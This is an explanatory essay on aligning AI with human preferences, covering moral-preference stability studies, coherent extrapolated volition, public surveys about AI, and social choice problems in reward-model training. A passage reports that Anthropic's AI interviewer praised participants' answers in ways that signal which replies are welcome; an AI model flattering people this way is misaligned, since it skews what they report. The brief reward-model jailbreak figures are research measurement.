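Surveys for AI systems usually ask each person once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested whether people would give the same answers again. They showed people pairs of invented patients who both needed a kidney, and asked which patient should get the only one available.

Each participant had up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 pairs of patients in each session. Six pairs recurred, with the patients and their details reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise. The researchers meant three of these to be easy and three to be controversial. In one controversial pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had waited 5 years and had an elderly dependant. Patient B would gain 20 years, had waited 3 and had no dependants. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they would be able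 to work. Participants chose patient A 52.9% of the time.

The researchers ran two studies and analysed people who had answered at least half of the questions, which left 19 of 30 recruits in one study and 52 of 82 in the other. They counted how often each person made his or her more frequent choice. In the larger study, people departed from their usual choice at most 1% of the time in the easy pairs, and between 12% and 14% of the time in the controversial ones. The smaller study had only one pair that really divided people, and there the figure was about 10%. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10–18%, which is higher than the figures for the individual pairs.)

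These percentages look small partly because of how the researchers measured stability. A person who answered twenty times by tossing a coin would still agree with his more common answer about 59% of the time, so the highest reversal rate one could expect is roughly 41%, not 100%. Only 5 of the 52 people were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the inconsistent answers, since people took longer over the ones that broke with their usual choice. People were less consistent when the weights they seemed to give to factors like age and waiting time made the two patients nearly equal. Some may have been indifferent between the patients, though Boerstler and colleagues point out that the patients would not be indifferent to the outcome. The inconsistency is also a problem for software that is learning where a person draws the line, because the close cases,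 where answers are least reliable, are the most informative.

The researchers also built statistical models of people's choices and compared their predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the larger study, models of the same person on different days agreed 79.6% of the time, and models of different people agreed 73.4% of the time. These figures are weak evidence that people agree with themselves hardly more than with strangers, because the same-person models had more room for error. Each single-day model had at most 60 answers to learn from, while the models of different people used all their sessions. Even models of an imaginary person who followed fixed rules agreed only 88.6% of the time.

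The participants were few, mostly American, and had nothing at stake, so doctors or kidney patients might give more or less consistent answers than they did. The simple remedy is to ask the hard questions more than once and not to treat a narrow lead as a settled preference.

### What people would want if they knew more

One response to these problems is to set aside what people want now and ask what they would want under better conditions. The philosopher Peter Railton gave an influential version of this idea in the 1980s. In his view, something is good for Nadia if a fully informed version of her, thinking about the real Nadia's situation, would want the real Nadia to want it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

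1. What is good for Nadia must be something that she could care about. Otherwise it would be odd to call it good *for her*.
2. What she wants now may be bad for her, because she lacks facts or reasons badly.
3. A version of her without these failings would still have her concerns, but would not make her mistakes.
4. So what that version would want for her is the right standard for her good.

The theory is about what the informed Nadia would want *for* the real Nadia, because the two have different needs. The informed Nadia already knows about the coffee, so she has no use for a sleep diary, but she would want the real Nadia to keep one.

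The third step is the weakest. A woman who knew all the facts about every life open to Nadia might be so unlike her that it is unclear why Nadia should defer to her. Whoever describes this woman also has to decide whether she knows only the statistics on sleep or can also vividly imagine the friendships that the videos help to keep going. They have to decide whether she is calm, too. One might insist on calm because calm people decide better, but that assumes a view of what a good decision is. Critics therefore suspect that whoever describes her puts in their own values at the start and then presents them as Nadia's.

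This objection has a decent reply in simple cases, because correcting Nadia's belief about coffee requires no values beyond her own wish to sleep. But it is much harder to say, without bringing in other values, whether an ideal Nadia would resent having two jobs. Shemmer also objects that the desires a fully informed person could reasonably wish to have don't match our intuitions about what makes a life go well. The debate continues, and *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli, 2025) answers several objections, including that such theories have dubious normative commitments and that nobody could feasibly reconstruct the preferences.

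Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, extended the idea to the whole of humanity. He wanted to know what goal to give an AI far more capable than people. He began with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision but not what Yudkowsky calls his volition. The AI should work out humanity's volition by predicting what people would wish for if they:

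- knew more, as Fred would if he saw inside the boxes;
- thought faster, and so found better ways to get what they want;
- were more the people they wished to be, so that a man who hates his neighbour, but wishes he didn't, would not count as wanting him dead;
- had "grown up farther together", because people change by living and arguing with one another.

In Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI would act only where these predicted wishes agreed. A majority would not always be enough, because a strong, clear wish of 10% of people could block a weak, confused preference of 60%. Making something happen would take more agreement than preventing it. He also wanted people to be able to change the method itself, if they would wish to on reflection.

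He proposed this partly because he thought the programmers of such an AI deserved no more say than anyone else. He also thought that morality had improved over time, so an AI that locked in today's views would preserve today's mistakes. Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, makes a related case for having a system discover what we would want on reflection, instead of programming in one moral theory.

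The proposal also depends on two premises, that an AI could make these predictions and that people should accept the results. Yudkowsky called making the predictions hopeless for ordinary programming and assumed an AI with general intelligence. He addressed the second premise by distinguishing wishes that a person would readily agree to after an explanation from those she would find incomprehensible. He thought that people helping a friend should stop at the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are too fond of interfering in others' lives for their own good. He allowed the AI longer predictions, but gave them more weight as warnings than as reasons to do something new.

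The worry about hidden values applies here too. Somebody has to decide that the imaginary people grow up together rather than apart, and that their wish to be kinder counts for more than their wish for revenge. Letting people revise the method helps only if every reasonable starting point leads to the same final method. Yudkowsky acknowledged that this might not happen, in which case the programmers' first choice would still matter.

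Ideal people might also keep disagreeing. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists this among the main problems with the proposal. Yudkowsky's plan was that an AI facing too much confusion should wait, ask a programmer or shut down rather than guess. That is sensible for an untested superintelligence, but an ambulance service that waits for agreement leaves its ambulances where they are, which favours whoever lives nearby.

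Yudkowsky declared his essay obsolete before he had finished it, because he realised he was confusing a method for finding out what people want with a description of a pleasant future.

### Standards that suit the job

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a general assistant should not be guided by preferences, even improved ones. People construct preferences from their reasons and values, and change them as they learn, grow up or take up a new way of life. If someone becomes a different sort of person, their later preferences aren't necessarily better informed than their earlier ones, so more information won't show which the assistant should serve. If the assistant serves their current preferences, changing those preferences may also be easier than satisfying them.

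Their alternative is that a system should meet the standards appropriate to its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should do what a good assistant does. They suggest that a good assistant:

- does not assume that it knows what the person wants;
- helps with hard choices without pretending to know which option is best;
- respects the person's values and lets them change, without manipulating them;
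- takes other people's preferences and values into account, and may refuse to help to harm them.

Such an assistant might ask Nadia what she does after eleven and whether she has tried giving up the coffee. It might then offer a lock she can override after waiting a minute. It would not secretly slow her connection, even if it predicted she would thank it one day.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that developers already do something like this, whatever they call it. Raters who help train chatbots often judge how well an answer follows instructions or whether it is harmful, rather than whether they personally like it, so their choices are evidence about a standard. The researchers do not object to following preferences in narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people can usually say how they weigh price against quality.

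This describes what most people want from an assistant better than a list of their preferences would, and developers can act on it without predicting how anyone's character will develop. But a role can itself be bad. The standards of a good debt collector depend on what we think debt collectors should be allowed to do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to negotiate the standards. Where nobody has actually agreed, they suggest using standards that people *would* agree on. Someone then has to imagine the negotiation and decide what counts as a fair one, so the worry about the idealiser's values applies here too.

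### When people want something unjust

Suppose most of a town despises a minority who live on the outskirts and wants ambulances to reach them last. The wish is clear and steady, and it doesn't change when people learn how long the minority would wait. Some of the minority may even have come to accept it. A system that carried out this wish would give the majority what it wants, but it would be doing something terrible.

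Philosophers disagree about what makes such a wish wrong. A moral realist thinks that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone believes or wants, so the town's wanting something does not make it right. Realists can still treat people's moral judgements as evidence. The judgements of many independent and well-informed people deserve to be taken seriously, and those of people who stand to gain deserve less trust, but all of them can be wrong. Wants can also matter to a realist more directly, since it is usually bad for people to be miserable or frustrated.

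Constructivists hold that the right answer is the one people would reach by reasoning from a suitable standpoint, for instance as free and equal people who have to justify the rules to one another, and that no right answer exists apart from such reasoning. In that sense, what people want partly determines which answer is correct. Constructivists can still condemn the town's wish, because the minority could reasonably reject a rule that puts them last.

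Both views face familiar difficulties. The realist has to explain how anyone could know the moral facts, and what to do when others don't recognise them. Gabriel argues that even someone who had found the true morality could not reliably convince everyone else, and that building it into powerful AI anyway could become a form of domination. The constructivist has to justify the standpoint from which people are supposed to reason. Requiring them to treat one another as equals already assumes much of the morality their reasoning is meant to produce, but requiring only that they be consistent and well informed may leave the despised minority unprotected.

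Yudkowsky hoped to avoid choosing between these views. He reasoned that if some moral argument would persuade every open-minded person, then predicting what people would think on reflection would find it. A realist could still object that there may be moral truths human beings would never accept, however long they thought.

Gabriel thinks the dispute matters little for design, since a system has to follow somebody's beliefs about value either way, and he is mostly right. Suppose 80% of residents support keeping every ambulance in the centre. A realist would ask whether they knew the waiting times and how many lived in the centre. A constructivist would ask whether the outskirts had a fair chance to object, and whether supporters would still want the rule if they didn't know where in the town they would live. Both would have good reason to doubt the poll. They would disagree only if the whole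 town had met every condition of fair discussion and still chose the rule. The constructivist would then have to accept it, while the realist could still say everyone was wrong.

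## What do people say they want from AI?

What people say they want from AI depends a good deal on whom researchers ask and how they phrase the question. Anthropic ran two very large studies at almost the same time in late 2025. In one, the largest group wanted AI to help them do better work, while in the other, nearly half of the participants hoped it would cure diseases.

### Two studies by one company

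Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, reports on interviews with 80,508 people in 159 countries, conducted in 70 languages. For one week in December, the company invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to talk to an AI interviewer, a version of Claude. The interviewer asked everyone the same main questions and adapted its follow-ups to their replies. To find out what people wanted, it asked what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand. Claude then put each person's main wish into a single category.

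Anthropic (2026) also published the first results of its Public Record, a survey of the American public that includes people who never use AI. The polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 people aged 16 and over from its online panel in November and December. They chose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. These were the most common answers in each study:

| Interviews (one main wish each) | Share | Public Record (three hopes each) | Share |
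|---|---|---|---|
| Professional excellence | 18.8% | Curing diseases such as cancer or Alzheimer's | 48% |
| Personal transformation | 13.7% | Helping people with disabilities | 36% |
| Life management | 13.5% | Making technological progress | 23% |
| Time freedom | 11.1% | Making life easier in general | 23% |

In the interviews, a wish to cure diseases would normally count as "societal transformation", along with wishes to end poverty or deal with climate change. That whole category got 9.4% and came sixth out of nine.

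### Why the top wish differed

The Public Record has a national margin of error of 0.6 percentage points, so chance does not explain the difference. That margin covers only random variation in who answered, not the effect of asking a different question.

Part of the difference comes from the number of options and choices. The interviews sorted one wish per person into nine categories, so the average category got about 11%. The survey gave each person three choices from 17 hopes, so the average hope got about 18%. But curing disease got 2.7 times the survey average, while societal transformation got slightly less than the interview average, so the formats can't explain the whole difference.

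Recording only one wish per person can hide a wish that many people share. Suppose that curing disease is the main wish of 10 people out of 100, and the second or third wish of another 38. A researcher who records only main wishes will report 10%, while one who lets everybody choose three will report 48%, and both will be right about the same 100 people. Something like this may have happened in the interviews. Learning was the main wish of only 8.4%, but when Anthropic had Claude look for benefits that people mentioned anywhere in the conversation, 33% had talked about learning. (Many of them were describing what AI had already done for them, so these were not all wishes.)

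A list also reminds people of things. Someone who sees "curing diseases" among 17 options may sincerely choose it even though it would not have occurred to her in conversation. But she can't choose anything missing from the list.

The interviewer's question also pointed people towards their own lives. A participant who published the conversation as *anthropic research subject #80,508* was asked to imagine that AI "could help you with anything in your life". Someone could answer with a cure for malaria, but help with email is a more natural reply. Pollsters get different answers about people's own lives and about society, even in the same survey. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20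 years and 16% a positive one. For the effect on themselves, the figures were 31% and 23%.

Finally, the two studies reached different people. Only 6% of American adults told Pew that they used Claude. People who use a chatbot regularly have usually found some use for it, often at work, so it isn't surprising that they want more help there. They also tend to like AI. Claude rated 67% of the interviewees as positive about AI overall, and no country fell below 60%. But in Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, no more than three in ten adults were mainly excited about AI in any of the 25 countries. Pew let people answer that they were equally excited and concerned, which lowers the figure, but familiarity also seems to matter. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 39% of South Koreans who had heard a lot about AI were more excited than concerned, compared with 19% of those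 who had heard a little.

These explanations could all be true at once, and the published figures don't show how much each contributed. A cleaner test would be to give the list of 17 hopes to Claude users and ask the general public the magic-wand question.

### The fear of losing jobs

The two studies also found different levels of worry about jobs. In the interviews, 22.3% of people raised worries about jobs and the economy, while 64% of Americans in the Public Record were worried about job loss. Both studies allowed people to report several fears, and the interviewees reported 2.3 on average, so a one-answer limit can't explain the gap.

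The survey made it much easier to count as worried than the AI interviews did. YouGov showed people 20 possible harms and asked how worried they were about each on a five-point scale. Anthropic counted everyone who chose anything above the lowest point, so slight unease about job losses counted the same as severe worry. The AI interviewer didn't suggest any harms. It asked whether AI could develop in ways "contrary to your vision or what you value". An accountant who has just spent ten minutes describing how AI gets her home earlier might mention privacy but not job loss, which she would have ticked at once on a list.

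The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the gap comes from the difference in samples. In the Public Record, 54% of people who used AI at work every day were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of those who didn't use AI at all. In the interviews, 24.6% of North Americans expressed concern about jobs and the economy. Comparing the daily users with the North American interviewees reduces the gap from about 42 points to 29, so the difference in samples may explain nearly a third of it, and the questions and coding most of the rest. The estimate is rough because people who use some AI tool at work every day may still differ from Claude users who agree to an interview.

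The way interviews are coded can alone change a result by about ten percentage points. When Claude classified people's answers to the question about concerns, 26.7% of people were worried that AI was unreliable. When it looked for the same problem anywhere in the interview, the figure was 37%.

Another wording produces an even higher number. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of U.S. jobs over the next ten years. This is a prediction, which people can make without being afraid for anyone in particular. The figures of 22%, 64% and 79% could therefore all be accurate, and someone who wants to show that the public is calm or terrified can choose the one that supports their claim.

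People's worries are also a poor guide to who is at risk. In the Public Record, 56% feared that people would become unable to think without AI. Only about a fifth of them would feel much disruption if AI became unavailable tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who weren't worried. A company that wanted to help dependent users could easily miss them if it looked among the most worried.

### From email to dinner with the family

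The interviews have a clear advantage over a list because the interviewer could ask why. Many people first mentioned productivity. When the interviewer asked what they hoped it would make possible, they often talked about life outside work, such as automating email so they could spend more time with family. One office worker in Colombia said that being more efficient had let them cook with their mother the previous Tuesday instead of finishing tasks.

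A developer who stops at a worker's first answer about what she wants from AI might build a tool that gets through twice as many emails. But her boss may respond by giving her twice as many clients, and she will get home no earlier. A freelance software engineer in France told the interviewer that his ratio of work to rest hadn't changed at all, because he now had to run faster to stay in place. If the worker wants to be home for dinner, a tool that holds non-urgent messages until morning might help her more.

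People partly form their preferences while answering, and follow-up questions can shape them. In the published transcript, the participant wanted help with research and planning, and the interviewer asked what this would "free you up to actually do". The wording implies that the help is meant to free up time for something else. This participant didn't mention family, and talked about wanting to direct creative work like the conductor of an orchestra. The interviewer called that "a powerful image" and praised several later answers too. Human interviewers usually learn to avoid such praise because it shows people which kinds of answers are welcome.

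Anthropic acknowledges several of these weaknesses. The interviewees were active users who already found Claude valuable, and they described their hopes before their fears, which may have made them focus on the positive. The researchers excluded people who didn't answer the question about concerns, but those who did may have put less effort into it because it came later. *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), Anthropic's later analysis of the same interviews, adds that they included only people with personal accounts, not business ones. The researchers often had to infer people's jobs and career stages from passing remarks, and they recommend checking the results with surveys that ask about both directly.

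Anthropic also has an interest in the results. It sells the product that people were discussing, and it wrote the questions, supplied the interviewer and used Claude to sort the answers and pick out quotations. Anthropic says the findings "help shape how we build Claude". That use is sensible, but a company that wants to improve its product will naturally ask what customers would like more of, and may not ask whether they would prefer less AI. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* makes a similar point about the company's own product conducting the interviews. Anthropic has still published unwelcome results, including Americans' very low trust in companies like itself.

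### Where the polls agree

In polls by different organisations that asked different questions, Americans consistently say that they want rules for AI and don't trust the companies that make it. This consistency warrants more confidence in these findings than in any single percentage.

In the Public Record, 71% of respondents said the government should be involved in developing and regulating AI, including 79% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans. Among people who used AI daily both at work and at home, 74% agreed, even though they were less worried about every harm listed, so support doesn't seem to depend much on AI use. Gallup, in research with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, also found that majorities supported government regulation, testing by independent experts and shared rules among companies.

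Support for restricting AI falls when the questions become more specific. In the Public Record, a majority wanted more than a minimal government role in only two of eight areas of regulation, privacy and child safety. Pew found that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, but only 27% of respondents in the Public Record chose slowing it down for safety as one of their three priorities for the industry. More chose making companies legally liable for harm (47%) and putting safety before growth (44%).

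Pollsters have asked about trust in companies in several ways:

| Source | Answer | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Public Record, late 2025 | Trust AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used | 15% |
| Gallup, 2026 | Trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly | 27% |
| Pew, February 2026 | Have little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% |

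AI companies ranked last for trust among the institutions in the Public Record, but most of the others also scored low. State and local government got 19%, and the federal government and international bodies got 20% each. Only independent experts did much better, at 43%. Much of this distrust has little to do with AI. When Gallup (2026) asked in June about confidence in institutions generally, 20% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in large technology companies, compared with 9% for Congress.

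Many people want the government to regulate AI but doubt that it will do so well, and these views are compatible. Gottfried and colleagues report that in 2024, 62% of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, rising to 67% in 2026. But when Pew asked in March 2025 whether people *trusted* the country to regulate AI effectively, only 47% did not. The difference in wording probably explains this better than a 15-point fall in doubt followed by a 20-point rise.

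Party loyalty matters too. Between 2024 and 2026, as the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share without confidence in government regulation fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. Some of these people were presumably judging whoever was in office rather than government regulation in general.

Opinion about AI itself can also change quickly, so a model trained on one year's poll can be out of date by the next. In 2025, 31% of Americans told Gallup that AI did more harm than good, and a year later 39% did. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 36% to 47%.

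### Asking about the neighbourhood first

All these pollsters began with AI and asked what people thought of it. *Making good* (O'Keeffe, 2025) describes a different approach. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, held discussions with 47 people in Belfast, Brixton and Southampton about what makes a good community and society, and whether AI would help or get in the way. Local researchers helped run the project and, according to the institute, helped it reach people whom nobody normally asks.

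The participants talked about fairness, social connection and public services that let people live with purpose. They accepted that AI mattered to the British economy, but saw economic growth as only one part of the public good. They weren't convinced by programmes that start with AI and look for social problems to solve with it. They wanted people to use AI considerately and "only where necessary and effective", and their own communities to have more control over it.

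Anthropic's magic-wand question is about what AI should do, so people would find it hard to answer that the bus service needs fixing first. A hospital or council considering AI needs to hear such answers before it buys anything.

But 47 people in three places can't represent a country, and O'Keeffe presents the work as a complement to national surveys. The institute's researchers also drafted the final list of expectations from what participants had said, then developed it with them in a last workshop. The institute campaigns for public involvement, so it has an interest in finding that the public wants to be involved. Almost nobody opposes fairness or care for the vulnerable, so participants who agreed on these principles might still have disagreed about a particular system.

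### Differences between countries

Americans are more worried about AI than people in most other countries surveyed. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, the median share of people who were more concerned than excited about AI was 34%. It was about half in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, and 16% in South Korea. Pew Research Center (2026) put the American figure at 52% in June, while 9% were more excited than concerned. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, which draws on polling in 32 countries, found that Americans were the most likely to expect AI to make their country's economy worse. People in Canada, Australia and Britain were also relatively nervous.

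Trust in regulators varies even more. Pew found that 89% of Indians and 74% of Indonesians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, but only 22% of Greeks did. Indians and Greeks would therefore react very differently to a proposal to leave the hard decisions about AI to national governments.

Some survey results that seem to show optimism about AI are ambiguous. Stanford HAI (2026) describes Southeast Asian countries as among the most optimistic, and reports that more than 80% of people in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore think AI will profoundly change their lives within three to five years. That figure could include people who expect the change to be for the worse. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) found that excitement and nervousness were nearly equal worldwide, and that the same people often felt both.

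Anthropic's interviews also show regional differences in what people want. Starting a business was a more common wish in Africa, Latin America and much of Asia, where people described AI as a way around a lack of funding and staff. Help with managing daily life was more common in North America and Oceania. Western Europeans worried more than others about surveillance (17%, compared with 7% in East Asia).

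These comparisons are useful for ideas but a risky guide to whole countries. Pew found that Brazilians were among the most concerned and South Koreans among the least. In Anthropic's interviews, by contrast, negative views were more common in East Asia (34.5%) than in Latin America and the Caribbean (26.3%). A country can differ from its region, but Brazilians who pay attention to Claude are probably also unlike the average Brazilian Pew interviewed face to face.

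### What "cure disease" leaves open

When polled about their hopes for AI, very few Americans chose therapy or reducing loneliness, so a company that sells AI companions shouldn't claim strong public demand for them. But one in ten American adults told Pew that they used chatbots for emotional support, and the low ranking doesn't mean this help is unimportant to them.

A popular hope is much less useful when the designer has to give something up to achieve it. Curing disease was the most popular hope in the Public Record, and hardly anyone is against it. Suppose a laboratory takes this as its instruction. It still has to decide:

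- Which diseases should come first? Alzheimer's affects many old people in rich countries, malaria kills mainly small children in Africa, and people with a rare disease may have nobody else working on it.
- Should it look for cures, or would the same money save more lives through prevention?
- Whose medical records can it use, and does it need each patient's permission?
- How much testing should a new drug have? More testing protects future patients, but some people who are ill now will die before it ends.
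- Who gets the treatment while it is scarce, and who pays?
- How freely should its chatbot discuss viruses? The same detailed answer could help someone to design a vaccine or a weapon.

People who share the same hopes for AI can still disagree about the specifics. *UK Compass*, a report that deserves some caution because its publisher is little known, describes a survey in which 2,774 British adults chose between safety and economic opportunity on six issues. Large majorities chose safety on four, but opinion was almost evenly split on sharing National Health Service data, the kind of data that a laboratory looking for cures would want.

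Knowing that people hope AI will cure cancer doesn't tell engineers how to set up even a narrow medical tool. Suppose a system screens 1,000 people for a cancer that 10 of them have. On a sensitive setting, it finds 9 of the cancers and wrongly flags 90 healthy people. On a stricter setting, it finds 7 and wrongly flags 20. The sensitive setting therefore finds two more cancers but causes 70 more false alarms, or 35 for each extra cancer, and each false alarm may mean a painful biopsy and two weeks of fear. A pollster could describe both settings and ask people which they would want at their own hospital. The answers would help engineers far more than another survey confirming that hope.

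## Can conflicting wants be combined into one instruction?

After people say what they want from an AI system, its developer still has to combine their answers into one rule. Two reasonable ways of doing this can produce opposite rules from the same answers. Sometimes, whichever rule the developer picks, most people will prefer a different one.

### A majority that goes round in circles

Suppose 300 people rank three ways for an assistant to respond when a user asks which party to vote for. It can decline (A), present both sides (B) or give a view (C). The 300 people fall into three equal groups:

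| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people who want AI to stay out of politics | A | B | C |
| 100 people who want as much information as possible | B | C | A |
| 100 people who like frankness and think false balance is worse than silence | C | A | B |

The first and third groups prefer A to B, so A beats B by 200 to 100. B beats C by the same margin, and C beats A. Majority voting therefore produces no consistent ranking, even though every person has one.

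Voting in rounds only hides the problem. If people choose between A and B first and then vote between the winner and C, C wins. If they start with B against C, A wins, and if they start with A against C, B wins. Whoever sets the order can therefore choose the result, even if everyone votes honestly.

Social choice theorists, who study ways of combining people's preferences, call this a Condorcet cycle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that cycles become almost certain as more people rate a chatbot's answers, but that can't be true in general. If people rank three options at random, the chance of a cycle levels off at about 9% as more people take part. Cycles become more likely as the number of options grows, and a chatbot could give millions of different answers to one question. But real people don't rank at random, and cycles are rarer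 when their opinions are similar.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this kind of trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. He considered rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking, and set five conditions:

- The rule gives an answer whatever rankings people submit.
- The collective ranking is consistent, so if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
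- If everyone prefers A to B, the collective ranking puts A above B.
- Whether A ranks above B depends only on how people rank A against B, and not on what they think of C.
- No one person's ranking always prevails.

No rule meets all five. Majority voting fails on consistency, as the political example shows. Giving points for each place in a ranking always produces a consistent result, but it lets a third option interfere. Say 100 people compare a direct answer to a medical question with a cautious one, and 60 prefer the direct answer. The developer then adds a copy of the cautious answer with a spelling mistake, which everyone likes slightly less than the original. Each person gives 2 points to their favourite, 1 to the next and none to the last:

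| Answer | Points from each of the 60 | Points from each of the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2 | 0 | 120 |
| Cautious | 1 | 2 | 140 |
| Cautious, with a spelling mistake | 0 | 1 | 40 |

The cautious answer now wins, although nobody has changed their preference between it and the direct one. This points system is called the Borda count, after Jean-Charles de Borda. Even if the third answer were bad, the 40 could get the same result by pretending to prefer it to the direct one.

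Collective decisions can be meaningful despite Arrow's theorem. Every rule will break at least one of the theorem's conditions for some set of rankings, but it may work well for the rankings people actually have. The theorem also covers only rules that use rankings alone, without accounting for how strongly people feel. So conflicting wants can be combined, but somebody first has to decide which condition matters least, and people may disagree about that too.

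### Voting on reasons and conclusions

A behaviour document contains both general principles and verdicts on particular cases, so a company might let people vote on each line. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that this can also go wrong. Suppose everyone agrees that an assistant should explain how to pick a lock if, and only if, the information is easy to find elsewhere and most people who ask have an honest reason.

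| | Easy to find elsewhere? | Mostly honest? | Explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Next 100 people | Yes | No | No |
| Last 100 people | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each of the two reasons for explaining, but a majority also votes against explaining, so a document compiled from these votes would contradict itself. List and Pettit proved that any rule for combining opinions will produce such contradictions for some sets of opinions if it gives everyone equal weight, reaches a verdict on every statement, and decides each statement in the same way, based only on people's views on that statement.

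The company could vote only on the reasons and deduce the conclusion from them, and the assistant would then explain. It could also vote only on the conclusion, and the assistant would then refuse. I would usually choose to vote on the reasons, because agreed reasons can also guide the assistant in cases nobody voted on. In this example both reasons are factual claims, so checking them would be better than voting on them.

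### Strength of feeling

Suppose 60 people slightly prefer response X and 40 strongly prefer response Y. X wins a simple vote by 60 to 40, but if a slight preference counts as 1 unit and a strong one as 3, Y wins by 120 to 60.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a hypothetical example of a company that trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers. Most of them are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income American students pay for college, so the assistant learns to mention it less. Most users then have slightly less to read, but a poor student may never learn that she could afford college.

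Adding up how strongly people feel would protect her, but nobody has a reliable way to compare one person's 3 units with another's. People can also exaggerate, so once the 40 learn that strength counts, they can claim 10 units each, and the 60 will soon do the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous.

Even perfect measurements of how much each person benefits would leave a choice about how to combine them. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) compare a response worth 2 units to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The two responses tie when people's benefits are added, but the first wins when they are multiplied, because 2 × 2 is more than 3 × 1.

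### Training on human feedback is already a vote

Companies that train chatbots on human feedback already combine conflicting wants, usually without discussing how. Their reward models give each answer a single score, even when raters disagree about that answer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares the training formula to a "hidden ballot box".

Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that the standard method of training a reward model on raters' comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, assuming unlimited comparisons spread evenly over all pairs of answers and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Here, an answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

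The proof is short. Training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over all the answers, matches its actual one. Write r(y) for the score of answer y, and count an answer as tying with itself. Then:

Average actual win rate of y = average, over all answers z, of 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

The right-hand side rises with r(y), so an answer that wins more often on average must get a higher score.

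In the medical example, 60% of raters prefer the direct answer to each of its two rivals, so it averages 60%. The cautious answer gets 40% against the direct one but 100% against its own misspelt copy, so it averages 70% and gets the highest score. Halpern and colleagues point out that chatbots are especially prone to this problem because they produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Developers can give less weight to answers that have many near-copies, but they must then decide when two answers count as the same.

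In the political example, A, B and C each win half their comparisons on average, so the model scores them as equally good, even though none of the 300 people is indifferent between them.

The Borda count favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. That may suit a general assistant, although critics complain that it rewards blandness. A food-donation service, described in the next section, adopted it deliberately, but chatbot developers can change the rule without noticing. According to Halpern and colleagues, many of them first replace raters' split opinions with the majority's choice, treating the minority as noise. The method then ranks answers by how many rivals they beat in a majority vote. The direct answer beats both of its rivals, so this change to the data reverses the result.

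Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the effect of mixing standards, using a public dataset in which raters had judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They gave reward models pairs of answers to "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. A model trained on helpfulness alone scored the harmful answer higher 52.4% of the time, compared with 3.7% for a model trained on harmlessness alone and 25.1% for one trained on both.

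They then trained a model to give each answer a range of scores, which was wider where the raters' choices conflicted, and judged answers by the bottom of the range. This cut the jailbreak figure to 13.4%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The tests covered reward models rather than finished chatbots, but they suggest software can detect some disagreements even when nobody recorded what the raters disagreed about.

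Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that the Borda count gives raters an incentive to misreport their preferences. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove this incentive. Its main example is random dictatorship, which follows the wishes of one person picked at random. Nobody gains by lying, since a person's answer matters only if they are picked, but the person picked may have very odd views.

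### When everyone agrees and the model doesn't

A real reward model can't give every answer its own free score, because it has to score answers that no rater has seen. It does so by learning what each feature of an answer is worth, and this ties the scores together. Here is an invented case with two features, length and whether the answer cites a source:

| Answer | Extra pages | Cites a source | Score after training |
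|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | No | 0 |
| Medium | 2 | Yes | 0.27 |
| Long | 3 | Yes | 0.54 |

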